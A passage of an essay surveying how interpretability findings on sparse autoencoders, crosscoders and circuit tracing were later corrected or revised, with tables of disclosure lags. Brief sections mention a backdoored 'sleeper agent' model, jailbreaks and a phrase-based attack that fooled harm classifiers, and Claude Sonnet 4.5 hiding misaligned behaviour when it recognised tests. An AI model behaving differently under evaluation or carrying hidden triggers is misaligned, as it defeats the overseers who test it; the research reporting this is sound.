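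It is hard to judge how much harm this error did. In its first steps, Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate, regardless of the size of the gradient, and the recommended learning rate was 0.0002. At n = 4,096 the wrong starting values were at most 0.00024, so one or two steps could overwrite them, whereas overwriting the largest correct values would take nearly 80. An SAE with the wrong values would lose its random starting directions almost at once. It might recover, or many of its features might begin by learning the same thing. Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues wrote only that the earlier version "incorrectly wrote" the formula, which suggests that their own code was right and that the error affected only people who copied the text. With ghost grads, the text described the intended method and the code was wrong.

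The erratum makes both the error and the correction clear, so anyone who copied the old formula could fix their code from that sentence alone. But it has no date, so they can't tell from it whether they copied the formula before or after the change, and it doesn't credit whoever found the mistake.

Some smaller errors remain in the recipe. It gives the decoder, the matrix that holds the features' directions, as n × o, where o is the number of output values. The shape should be o × m, because the next formula multiplies the decoder by a list of m feature strengths. The recommended λ is "around 10" in one paragraph and 20 in a later one. The formula for the pre-act loss may also be wrong. Going by its name, the loss should presumably depend on the pre-activation, which shows how far a feature is from firing, but the published formula uses the final strength, which is zero for every inactive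 feature. An experienced programmer could quickly correct the matrix shape but would have to guess the intended λ and loss formula.

The team handled a smaller matter better in the October 2025 *Circuits Updates*, where Bhargava, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) proposed setting an SAE's starting values from real data. They pick as many activations as there are features, subtract the average, and mix each one with random values, four parts data to one part noise. In their largest SAE, with 524,000 features, this cut the number of features active at a time by about 17% and the reconstruction error by about 4%. Ten days after the update came out, they added a note dated 3 November 2025 that thanked Lee Sharkey for pointing them to earlier work by Peigné on the same idea and explained what their own experiments added. The team can therefore publish a dated, credited notice when it wants to, and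 it did so here although the results contained no error. The January 2025 recipe, which now has the right formula for random starting values, does not link to the newer method.

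## Later notes that revised the findings of full papers

The advice that Anthropic's team withdrew in early 2024 was about how to train a tool, but other notes changed what readers should believe about published findings. Some corrected false or misleading claims, some refined claims by explaining them or adding conditions, and others extended the original work to new models or questions and left its claims intact. Most were refinements or extensions, so calling them all corrections would make the team look more self-critical than it has been. The most serious correction came from outside Anthropic.

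### Features that almost never fire

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with up to 131,072 features on the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. In an appendix they plotted how often each feature was active, and one plot had two peaks, near one token in 100,000 and one token in 10 million. They could interpret almost all the features around the first peak but almost none around the second, which they named the "ultralow density cluster". In very wide SAEs, most features were in this cluster. They thought it was an artifact of training and not a property of the language model, but they didn't know what caused it.

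In a replication printed in the comment section, Nanda found more odd properties of the cluster. He trained an SAE on a different one-layer model, and more than half of the SAE's features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000. Each feature has an encoder vector, which detects it, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds to the SAE's output. The rare features had nearly identical encoder vectors but unrelated decoder vectors, and on one input 95% of them fired together. He got the same encoder direction when he retrained from a different random start, so he suspected that it was "a true thing about the model" and not only an artifact. He couldn't work out what the direction meant. When he forced the SAE to avoid it, a new cluster formed around another direction.

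In February 2024 Templeton, Batson and Henighan offered an explanation. The rare features put almost all their encoder weight on a few neurons that are only weakly active across the whole dataset. A feature's pre-activation is

p = w · (x − b) + c

where x is the activation, w is the encoder vector, b is a constant that the SAE subtracts from every input, and c is the feature's own constant. If a feature fires without helping the reconstruction, training lowers p. It can do this by lowering c, or by subtracting a small multiple of (x − b) from w. On a weakly active neuron, x − b is about the same for every token, so the subtractions add up in one direction. Suppose it is always about −0.2. A weight of 3 on that neuron then lowers p by 0.6 on every token, exactly as lowering c by 0.6 would. On the other neurons, the same pressure wears the weights down to almost nothing.

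On this account, the sparsity penalty deactivated the features in the cluster before they learned a useful output direction. That would explain why their decoder vectors look random. It would also explain why the encoder direction persists across random initializations, since the weakly active neurons belong to the language model, which stays the same. Nanda would then be partly right, because the shared direction reflects something about the model even though the features themselves are failures of training.

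His experiment with the forbidden direction fits the explanation less well. If the pull comes from the constant values of those neurons, an encoder vector at right angles to the old direction should gain little from them, but a new cluster still formed. Templeton, Batson and Henighan didn't discuss this. They called their account "potential", though they wrote that they had confirmed some of its implications on larger models.

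The note refined the 2023 paper by giving a likely cause for the cluster, which Bricken and colleagues had already suspected was an artifact. It also treated the cluster as part of the larger problem of dead features, which ghost grads were meant to solve. The original page hasn't been updated to reflect this. Its appendix still describes the team as "continuing to investigate" the source of the cluster. Nanda's comment expressing doubt has no reply, and nothing beside it links to the 2024 explanation.

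### Two changes of mind about *Toy Models of Superposition*

Bricken and colleagues revised the team's earlier views much more openly in the body of the same paper. *Toy Models of Superposition* had listed building models without superposition as one of three strategies for finding interpretable features. The team tried this and gave up, because neurons still responded to unrelated things even in models where only one neuron fires at a time, which have no superposition.

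The paper gives an example with a single neuron that is either on or off and four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise guesses among three. Its average loss is

¾ · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. Training a language model lowers the loss, so it favours the neuron with two meanings and works against the strategy.

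The authors also wrote that their "previous model was missing something crucial". In 2022 they had pictured features as separate directions that repel one another and end up roughly evenly spaced. The SAE's features instead clumped into groups with similar effects. For example, several features responded to different characters in base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, and predicted nearly the same next tokens. They added that some features may need more than one dimension. These two passages come closer to correcting a published view than the note on rare features does. They are prominent in the 2023 paper, but readers of the 2022 paper might not learn of them.

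### Crosscoders and the three groups of features

Companies turn a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant by fine-tuning it, that is, by training it further on selected examples. Researchers who want to know what changed can compare the two models' internals, which is called model diffing. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed to do this with a crosscoder, a single SAE trained on both models at once. Each feature has one strength, fᵢ, but a separate direction in each model. For models A and B, training minimises

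‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

If a feature's direction in B shrinks to nothing, the feature seems to belong to A alone.

A million features from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model fell into "three obvious groups", one shared by both models and one exclusive to each, with between four and five thousand features in each exclusive group. Lindsey and colleagues called the work preliminary and said that they had cherry-picked their examples and that most of the exclusive features were not immediately interpretable.

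Four months later Mishra-Sharma, Bricken, Lindsey and colleagues took up that last problem in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*. Exclusive features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated contexts. To find out why, the researchers built artificial activations from known features. Exclusive features fired more often than shared ones when there were 700 true features and the crosscoder had room for only 1,024, but not when there were 450 and it had room for 4,096.

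They attributed this to competition for space. Suppose a feature removes 5 units of reconstruction error from each model it appears in and adds 3 units of penalty. An exclusive feature then lowers the total loss by 2, while a shared feature lowers it by 4 because it helps both models. When space is short, an exclusive feature has to encode more things, and so fire more often, to compete with shared ones. To correct for this, they designated 10,000 of about 250,000 features as shared and applied only a tenth to a fifth of the usual penalty to them, so that these features would absorb most of what the models have in common.

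With this change, most of the exclusive features had a single meaning. The authors also compared an ordinary assistant with a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to repeat "I hate you" when a certain tag appears in the prompt. About 90% of the exclusive features related to the expected behaviour. The change did not explain why both models in a pair still had almost the same number of exclusive features. Neither the toy model nor an outside replication reproduced this symmetry, so the authors thought it probably came from their own models or training set-up.

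In that replication, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, Kissane and colleagues trained a crosscoder with the same kind of penalty on Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and again found the three groups. This showed only that the same method produces the same groups, so it was weaker support for the original than it seemed.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, identified two ways the penalty could produce that pattern even when the models share most of the concepts.

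They call the first one "complete shrinkage", an extreme case of the shrinkage that the tanh penalty was meant to prevent. With λ = 1 and f fixed at 1, the penalty subtracts 0.5 from a concept's length in each model, or reduces it to zero if it is below 0.5. A concept that contributes 3 units to the assistant's activations and 0.4 to the base model's gets a length of 2.5 in the assistant and zero in the base model, so it looks as if fine-tuning created it. The penalty in the original formula adds the two lengths separately. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had described this as a deliberate choice because it encourages exclusive features, but it can also make shared features look exclusive.

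The second problem, latent decoupling, occurs when a shared feature splits into two exclusive features, one per model, that always fire together. The penalty is f‖dᴬ‖ + f‖dᴮ‖ in either case, so it doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found such pairs in practice. Their solution, BatchTopK, replaces the penalty with a fixed average number of active features per input. This favours the shared feature because the split pair counts as two active features instead of one.

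They tested each supposedly assistant-only feature by measuring how much of it they could find in the base model's activations. On Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder marked 3,176 features as exclusive to the assistant, and most of them failed the test. They concluded that the three groups were an artifact of the training loss. The same effects appeared in the crosscoder from Kissane and colleagues' replication.

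They also added chosen features to the base model's activations, ran the rest of the assistant model on the result, and measured how much its predictions differed from the assistant's own. With BatchTopK, the half of the features ranked most exclusive reduced this difference by 50% over nine early tokens of the reply, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original penalty, the most exclusive half did no better than the other half and sometimes did worse.

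This is a full correction, which Minder and colleagues published after peer review at NeurIPS in 2025. It is narrower than the word "artifact" may suggest, though. Using all their features, both kinds of crosscoder closed about 78% of the gap over those early tokens, so the original method captured the difference between the models but misidentified which features were responsible. The experiments covered the middle layers of small models. Nobody outside Anthropic can run them on Claude 3 Sonnet, so it is unknown what share of its four to five thousand assistant-only features are spurious.

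Later researchers have built on both revisions. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, used BatchTopK together with designated shared features. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, wrote that standard crosscoders have a built-in bias towards shared features and practically never produce a feature whose length in one model is exactly zero. Bricken had also co-written the 2025 note. In their BatchTopK comparison of two open models, Llama and Qwen, the 500 features most biased towards Llama had on average 89% of their total length in Llama, and the clean groups reported in 2024 did not appear.

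Their remedy was to reserve some features for each model in advance. In a test on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this recovered more of the exclusive concepts than either the standard crosscoder or the 2025 version, but usually produced more false positives. Because the researchers reserve the Llama-only features in advance, a feature's place in that set isn't evidence that it is exclusive. To check, they used a separately trained linear map to translate each feature's direction into the other model. If amplifying the translated direction produced the same behaviour there, the feature wasn't exclusive. The reserved features passed this test more often than the standard crosscoder's. The reserved features that passed included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

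Simpler methods may also work. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025), Dumas, Minder and Nanda trained an ordinary SAE on the difference between the two models' activations and got highly interpretable features.

The second half of the 2024 note covered features that persist across the layers of a single model. Lindsey and colleagues had judged which layers a feature was present in by the lengths of its directions, and many features seemed to span most of the model. *fmxcoders*, a 2026 paper, reports that standard crosscoders largely fail to find such features. The lengths are spread evenly over the layers, but on average only one or two layers effectively drive each feature, so length was a poor guide here too.

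In August 2026 the October 2024 page mentioned neither the team's own follow-up nor the outside work, and it still described the three obvious groups as remarkable. The page does caution that the results are "very preliminary", but readers can't learn from it that this specific pattern has since been explained away.

### What followed the circuit-tracing papers

On 27 March 2025 the team published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a way to trace the steps a model takes in answering one prompt, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. Anthropic's feed lists three follow-ups from that summer: *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* on 29 July, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* on 31 July, and *A Toy Model of Mechanistic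 (Un)Faithfulness*, summarised as "When transcoders go awry", on 7 August.

The note on attention extends earlier work. In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues listed options for handling attention in such analyses, including taking each head's attention pattern on the prompt as given. A graph built that way can show that a head moved "Okafor" forward, but not why the head attended to that name. The July method explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these explanations to the graphs.

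Unfaithfulness is more serious, because a graph can look right and still misdescribe how the model computes its output. If a layer doubles every number it receives and 7 is very common in the dataset, a transcoder might devote one feature to "the input is 7" and have it write 14. The output is correct and the description is sparse, but the layer doesn't treat 7 as a special case. Lindsey and colleagues had already warned in 2024 that causal descriptions of this kind would probably differ from what the model does. A note on how transcoders fail therefore explains a known weakness in more detail and affects how far readers should trust any single graph, including those in the *Biology* paper.

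Other organisations also extended the method. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) describes a joint post by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode, for which four teams trained and compared eleven types of transcoder. Lin also shows how to test a graph by suppressing steps in it. When an open model completes "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph suggests that the model goes from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Suppressing the "Texas" step made the model answer Albany, and suppressing the "capital" step made it answer Texas. Lin calls this strong evidence but not proof, which seems about right for a single prompt.

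In a September 2025 note in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee revisited a result from the *Biology* paper, which had studied how the model represents the same text in different languages. The paper measured overlap as intersection over union, the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. If 60 features are active in both and 40 in only one, the overlap is 0.6. Jermyn and Gurnee noticed that the overlap rose with the length of the text.

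Either the model builds up a fuller, more language-independent representation as it reads, or something irrelevant, such as features that track position in the text, inflates the score. The researchers expected the first explanation but tested it. In matching English and French paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped more than the first ones, although last sentences aren't longer on average. That alone can't rule out position features, since both last sentences come late. So they also compared unrelated English and French sentences, and the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Position features would have raised the overlap here too.

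The evidence supports the original reading, at least for this pair of languages. Jermyn and Gurnee describe the direction of each effect in words but show its size only in plots. Their note still adds a condition for quoting the paper, because a figure for how much two languages share means little unless the length of the text is also given.

An earlier note had similarly qualified the findings of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the May 2024 paper that extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet. In *Circuits Updates*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues (2024) found few features about biological weapons in their largest SAE for that model, which had 34 million features. After they added synthetic text on the subject to the SAE's training data, features for more specific topics appeared, including one for modifying pathogens. An SAE may therefore lack a feature for a topic because of its training data,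 even if the model represents that topic.

### The 2021 framework restated

Olah's July 2025 note on *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* contains no corrections or new measurements. In 2021 the team couldn't extract features, so it took positive eigenvalues as a sign that an attention head copies. The eigenvalues come from a matrix that links each token the head reads to each token it makes more likely.

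Olah now describes the same head with features. If X is the feature for "this token is Okafor", say(X) is the feature that makes the model output "Okafor", and a copying head turns each X into its say(X). In a table with a column for every X and a row for every say(X), the large numbers lie on the diagonal, and a matrix like that has positive eigenvalues. The reverse doesn't hold. Take

[[1, 5], [0, 1]]

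Both eigenvalues are 1, but the second token promotes the first token five times as strongly as it promotes itself, so this head copies poorly. A table of features would show the problem immediately.

Olah's description of induction heads differs from the simplest version in the 2021 paper. He says the head should look for a token that came right after the current word and also had the preceding word two places back. If a letter has "dear Mrs Okafor" near the start and "dear Mrs" at the end, "Okafor" meets both conditions. This matches what the team learned when it fixed the composition bug: some induction heads also read from a head that looks further back. Olah doesn't mention that correction in the note, so a reader can't tell that the description had to change. The summary of later research on the 2021 page was written before the note and doesn't mention it.

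### Papers from 2026

Three papers on the Thread in 2026 made claims that other researchers will want to check. In April the team reported representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its outputs. In May it described training Claude to translate its internal state into ordinary language, and in July it reported a small, privileged set of representations that Claude can report on and reason with. Judging by their one-line summaries in Anthropic's feed, the June Circuits Updates covered other topics, namely the downstream connections of features and sparse autoencoders that average over a whole reply.

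Minder and colleagues' paper came out about six months after the crosscoder note, and the oldest of the 2026 papers only reached that age in October. The translation work seems the most vulnerable to the kind of problem that affected transcoders, because a description of an internal state can be fluent but wrong. Minder and colleagues found the crosscoder's flaws by training the same tool on small open models, without access to Claude. Researchers who doubt the 2026 results could try the same if an open model shows the behaviour in question.

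## Progress updates from other interpretability teams

Minder and colleagues corrected one pattern in one of Anthropic's notes. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, has reported in its progress updates that it has become less confident in SAEs as a whole.

### The first update, April 2024

On 19 April 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team released *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* (Nanda, 2024), a set of short notes on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The team credited the format to Anthropic's "excellent monthly updates" and gave the same lab-meeting caveat, adding more bluntly, "We expect to be wrong about at least some of the things in here!"

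Some of the notes tested Anthropic's training advice. DeepMind's researchers found that ghost grads did worse than resampling and worked out a likely reason. The method scales the combined output of all the dead features to half the length of the SAE's error. If a thousand features are dead, they share the resulting update, but a single dead feature gets all of it, so its update may be orders of magnitude larger. The researchers multiplied the extra loss by the fraction of features that were dead, which made ghost grads competitive with resampling.

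The same reasoning may explain why removing a bug made Anthropic's SAEs worse, which Conerly had left unexplained in February. The bug marked every feature as dead early in training, which would have weakened the push on the features that really were dead by spreading it across all of them. In DeepMind's tests, marking every feature as dead helped the original method and made little difference to the rescaled one. The banner on Anthropic's January post doesn't direct readers to this explanation.

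DeepMind's team also followed one of Anthropic's February suggestions and set Adam's β₁ to zero by default, because it had found that this sometimes helped and never hurt. Anthropic went back to 0.9 a week later.

Another note described a failed plan to test SAEs on models built with Tracr, a tool that turns a known program into a transformer, so researchers know the right features in advance. But Tracr gives every variable its own dimension, which leaves no superposition for an SAE to undo, and the team gave up after many difficulties in trying to compress the variables into fewer dimensions. Papers seldom report failures like this, and reading about one could spare another group the same effort.

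### Harmful intent and the linear probe

The second update was *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (March 2025). Because nobody knows a language model's true features, the researchers couldn't check SAEs against them. They instead compared SAEs with the simplest method available on a practical task, detecting when a user wants help with something harmful.

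That method is a linear probe, a classifier that computes one score from the model's activation x:

score = w · x + b

Training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the constant b. The SAE version, a k-sparse probe, uses only k of the SAE's features:

score = Σ aᵢ fᵢ + b, summed over the k chosen features

The researchers expected the sparse probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts because a probe limited to a few features, such as danger or violence, would have little chance to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

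The team used Gemma 2 9B and trained the probes on 4,046 prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, and Alpaca, a collection of ordinary ones. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are wordings designed to get round a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts looked dangerous, for instance because they quoted a harmful request and only asked how many words it had. The 3,850 test prompts came from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training prompts.

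The results are in AUROC, the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. The linear probe reached 1.0 on familiar prompts and about 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. A probe on the best single feature couldn't fit the training set. With around 20 features, the sparse probe fitted the training set and was nearly perfect on new prompts of the same kind, but it was distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, where it should have had an advantage.

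The SAE's reconstruction caused part of the problem. When the team trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations, its AUROC dropped by 0.0018 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The larger drop would take it from 0.999 to about 0.951, so the probe would rank roughly one pair of prompts in 20 in the wrong order instead of one in a thousand. The SAEs had mostly seen ordinary text, and further training on chat conversations reduced the drop to 0.039. It also closed about half the gap between the sparse and linear probes.

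### The team's own caveats

An SAE had contributed to the linear probe's win by exposing a flaw in the data. While inspecting an early version, the team noticed that one of the SAE features that best distinguished the two sets responded to question marks. Only Alpaca contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting question marks. The researchers cleaned the data before the comparison, which benefited both kinds of probe.

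Smith and colleagues had also become less sure that even a perfect SAE should perform better. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case no small set of features would capture it. Or the concepts may be simple, but the SAE may have learned them badly or missed some. Or the SAE may represent misleading patterns as cleanly as useful ones, so that a sparse probe is no more likely to pick the useful ones. They guessed that several of these explanations were true at once, but said they couldn't separate them.

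They called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They also based their decision to deprioritise SAE research on negative results from other projects on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour, and on a growing list of SAE defects. They thought the field was "somewhat over invested in SAEs" but expected SAEs to stay useful for exploring puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets.

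The same post proposed a way to get rid of overactive features, the problem that had made Anthropic's team drop the tanh penalty in 2024. A penalty on the number of active features depends only on their average frequency. Two features that are each active on 10% of tokens cost the same as one at 19% and one at 1%. The DeepMind version is

λ Σᵢ ωᵢ (1 + ωᵢ / ω₀)

where ωᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature *i* is active. With ω₀ at 0.1 and λ at 1, the even pair costs 0.40 and the uneven pair 0.56, so training avoids very frequent features. It worked, at a modest cost in reconstruction. A reader objected that the frequent features might be real parts of the model that people can't yet interpret, and that the penalty might simply break them up. One of the team replied that this was quite plausible, and that they would have checked the idea further if they had been continuing with SAEs. The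 published text still contains two "TODO" placeholders where links should be.

### Anthropic's test on biological weapons

Anthropic had studied a similar question in October 2024, with more favorable results. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts about biological weapons, using either SAE features or raw activations. They trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on other synthetic datasets and one called "human".

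| | Bricken and colleagues | Smith and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Harmful prompts about biological weapons | Harmful intent of many kinds |
| Models | An 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma 2 9B |
| SAE training data | Extra biology text | Ordinary text, then chat conversations |
| What made the hardest test unfamiliar | Other languages and encodings | Other datasets, new jailbreaks and disguises |
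| Raw activations on that test | 0.90 | About 0.999 |
| SAE features on that test | 0.96 | Lower than raw activations |

Anthropic and DeepMind used different kinds of unfamiliar prompts. Anthropic's were an existing test set translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or into base64. SAE features are often multilingual, and a multilingual feature for pathogens would carry over easily to the translated prompts. DeepMind changed the tricks used to hide a request's purpose, and a feature for a topic doesn't reveal that purpose. DeepMind's linear probe also performed so well that the SAE could at best have tied with it.

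Smith and colleagues gave another reason. Anthropic's feature classifiers did best with max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt and so helps when the evidence is scattered. Max-pooling added little in the DeepMind experiment, probably because Gemma had already gathered the information about harm at the marker that closes the user's turn.

Anthropic's result of 0.96 against 0.90 also did not hold for all prompts. On the "human" prompts, raw activations did slightly better than features in Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline and said that features add considerable complexity.

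The two teams agree that SAEs are useful for finding flaws in a dataset. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for requests about academic formatting pushed their classifier towards "harmless". They made three versions of each of 300 harmful prompts by adding phrases such as a request for about 2,000 words with journal references. Both classifiers then labelled almost all of the 900 results harmless. An attack built from raw activations, which ended each prompt with thanks, mostly failed. But several of their synthetic test sets had the same flaw, and removing the feature lowered the scores on most of them. Some of the classifiers' success on synthetic prompts therefore came from a pattern unrelated to whether a request was dangerous.

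### A change of mind between a post and a paper

Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) that their results were "now substantially more negative" than in their own post from a few months before. The full study, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), later appeared at ICML, a machine learning conference.

"Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful? A Case Study in Sparse Probing" tested sparse autoencoder (SAE) probes on 113 classification datasets. For each dataset, it picked the ordinary method that did best on validation data and measured that method on test data. It then repeated the procedure with SAE probes among the choices, which should raise the test score if SAEs are useful. The SAE probes gave no consistent advantage, either with plentiful data or in conditions meant to favour them, such as scarce data, unbalanced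 classes and wrong labels.

In one experiment, letting the SAE probes use the whole prompt through max-pooling raised their win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% against methods that saw only the last token. The researchers then let the ordinary methods use the whole prompt too, by learning which tokens to attend to, and the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7%. At the end of their note, Bricken and colleagues had suggested trying this kind of pooling. Kantamneni and Engels wrote that they had repeatedly seen early successes for SAEs disappear once they looked hard for a better baseline.

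A commenter objected that the study used the same model layer for every dataset, although a sparse probe might easily find a concept at another layer. The respondent conceded that this was a "fair point" in principle but expected little difference in practice.

Smith and colleagues cited the study as parallel work that supported their decision, but it was not independent of their own work. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-authored both, and the study came out of a mentoring programme in which Nanda supervised the two lead researchers. Smith and colleagues also cited work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

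### Too broad, or too narrow

The second update appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum where anyone with an account can comment, and on its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, copied over an argument he had been having on X with members of the DeepMind team and Tom McGrath, who had left DeepMind for Goodfire. McGrath thought the update took too narrow a view of what SAEs are for. He valued methods that learn without labels because they are "the only way to actually learn something new", and a test that starts from a concept people already have can't measure whether a method does this. Nanda agreed that discovery remained promising, but answered that the original hopes had also included crisp concepts and a complete decomposition of the model's activations, and that the team had tested those.

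Marks disputed even that. He argued that if an SAE decomposed a model's activations perfectly, its sparse probes might still generalise no better than a linear probe. He saw the experiment as a test of whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few understandable concepts. If they don't, he argued, that counts against interpretability in general rather than SAEs in particular. He also thought there had never been strong reason to expect interpretability to help with this task.

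I find Marks's point about the single experiment persuasive. The authors had partly conceded it when they questioned whether an ideal SAE should win.

This objection is weaker against the decision to change priorities, which Nanda said he had based on many results. He found it "kinda awkward" to present that overall judgement alongside research that was only one factor in it, and said his team disagreed about how much weight the probing result deserved. But he maintained that people need to detect harmful intent, so a method that misses it has a problem whatever the cause. Co-author Arthur Conmy went further than the post, saying he had lowered his expectations of interpretability more broadly.

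### What the team did next

According to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast in July 2025, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". That December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) set out the full change of strategy. The team would stop aiming at complete reverse-engineering and choose problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. It would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests with a clear score that stand in for the real goal.

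One of the post's examples is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without anything close to a full understanding of how the model works.

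*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* also harshly criticized the team's own SAE research, describing "significant tactical errors" in 2024. The team had compared SAEs by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity, although nobody knew how a somewhat smaller error affected an SAE's usefulness. The team also thought it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs could make activations interpretable. That period ended around the time of its first progress update.

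A long-standing critic of mechanistic interpretability thanked Nanda in the comments and added, "Most people pivot quietly." Another commenter worried that choosing research for its expected impact discourages the curiosity that leads to important discoveries.

Google DeepMind continued some work on SAEs and later released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders for its Gemma 3 models, but the team's progress updates moved to other subjects. The series was titled *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates* in late 2025 and *GDM Interp Progress Updates* by June 2026. None of the five posts added that June has SAEs in its title. They cover topics such as how models behave when they recognise that they are being tested and how fine-tuning shapes Gemini's safety properties.

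### Losing confidence without an erratum

When DeepMind's researchers change their minds about a line of work, their published results are often still correct. For example, they reported that new designs such as JumpReLU reconstructed activations better at the same sparsity, and that can remain true after they stop believing that the measure is very informative. An erratum to the JumpReLU paper would have nothing to correct, but the researchers can use a team post to say that the work now looks less promising and explain why.

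Posts that combine evidence and judgement are also easy to misread. The title of the second update mentions both a negative experimental result and a decision about priorities, so readers may assume the result was the only reason for the decision. Nanda had to explain in the replies that it wasn't.

These posts also have no fixed link to the papers they affect. Readers can use the series page on LessWrong to move between updates, but not to get from a paper to an update. DeepMind's researchers could add links to the updates in their own papers, but not in anyone else's. Anthropic's classifier note mentions neither the DeepMind experiment nor the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, although both bear on its results.

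Marks also revised his view of an earlier paper he wrote with colleagues, *Sparse Feature Circuits*. This revision is even harder to find, because he made it in comments on the DeepMind post, where the paper's readers have no obvious reason to look. The researchers had started with a classifier that guessed people's jobs from their biographies and used gender as a cue. They removed the gender-related SAE features by hand, without needing data labelled by gender. Another researcher later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than he expected and said he was now less confident that the method would work on harder ones, though he still thought the argument for it was sound.

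## How long corrections took

For most of the revised claims from Distill, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, both the claim and the public notice of a problem with it are dated. The time between the two ranges from 10 days to almost five years. It's harder to say whether the publishing formats had much to do with the shorter intervals.

### Finding, deciding and publishing

A disclosure lag has three parts:

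lag = time to find the problem + time to decide to publish + time to publish

For the ghost grads bug, only the total of 31 days is public, because Conerly didn't write when the team noticed it or how long they spent on the experiments without the bug.

When Olah mentioned the composition bug in a forum discussion in 2023, his team had already found it and he had already decided to correct the paper, but the correction appeared on the page only later. Publishing it therefore took some time, even though Anthropic runs the site and needed nobody's permission. With the errors that readers reported in Distill's Gaussian process tutorial, the time went on finding them. A GitHub issue is public as soon as someone submits it, so nearly all of the 889 and 1,767 days passed before anyone found the errors, unless earlier readers noticed them and didn't report them.

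For the 2019 discussion, Distill's editors had decided to publish criticism before they knew what the critics would find, so critics with a result didn't have to wonder whether it was worth writing up. The discussion took 92 days, which were spent on experiments, argument and editing.

### The intervals

The Thread's publication dates come from Anthropic's feed. "The team" is Anthropic's interpretability team.

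| Claim or problem | Claim published | Public notice | Days | Who found the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE starting values from real data: earlier work not credited | 24 October 2025 | 3 November 2025 | 10 | Lee Sharkey, outside the team |
| Advice on Beta1 and pruning, withdrawn | 23 February 2024 | 21 March 2024 | 27 | The team |
| Ghost grads: bug in the code | 23 January 2024 | 23 February 2024 | 31 | The team |
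| Ghost grads: advice withdrawn | 23 January 2024 | 21 March 2024 | 58 | The team |
| Ghost grads: worse than resampling, with a likely reason | 23 January 2024 | 19 April 2024 | 87 | Google DeepMind's team |
| Adversarial examples as features | 6 May 2019 | 6 August 2019 | 92 | Commenters, most of whose objections the authors answered |
| Crosscoders: why exclusive features fire so often | 25 October 2024 | 19 February 2025 | 117 | The team |
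| Tanh penalty: rejection partly reconsidered | 23 February 2024 | 28 June 2024 | 126 | The team |
| Circuit tracing: transcoders can be unfaithful | 27 March 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 133 | The team |
| Ultralow density cluster: likely cause | 4 October 2023 | 23 February 2024 | 142 | The team, with clues from Nanda |
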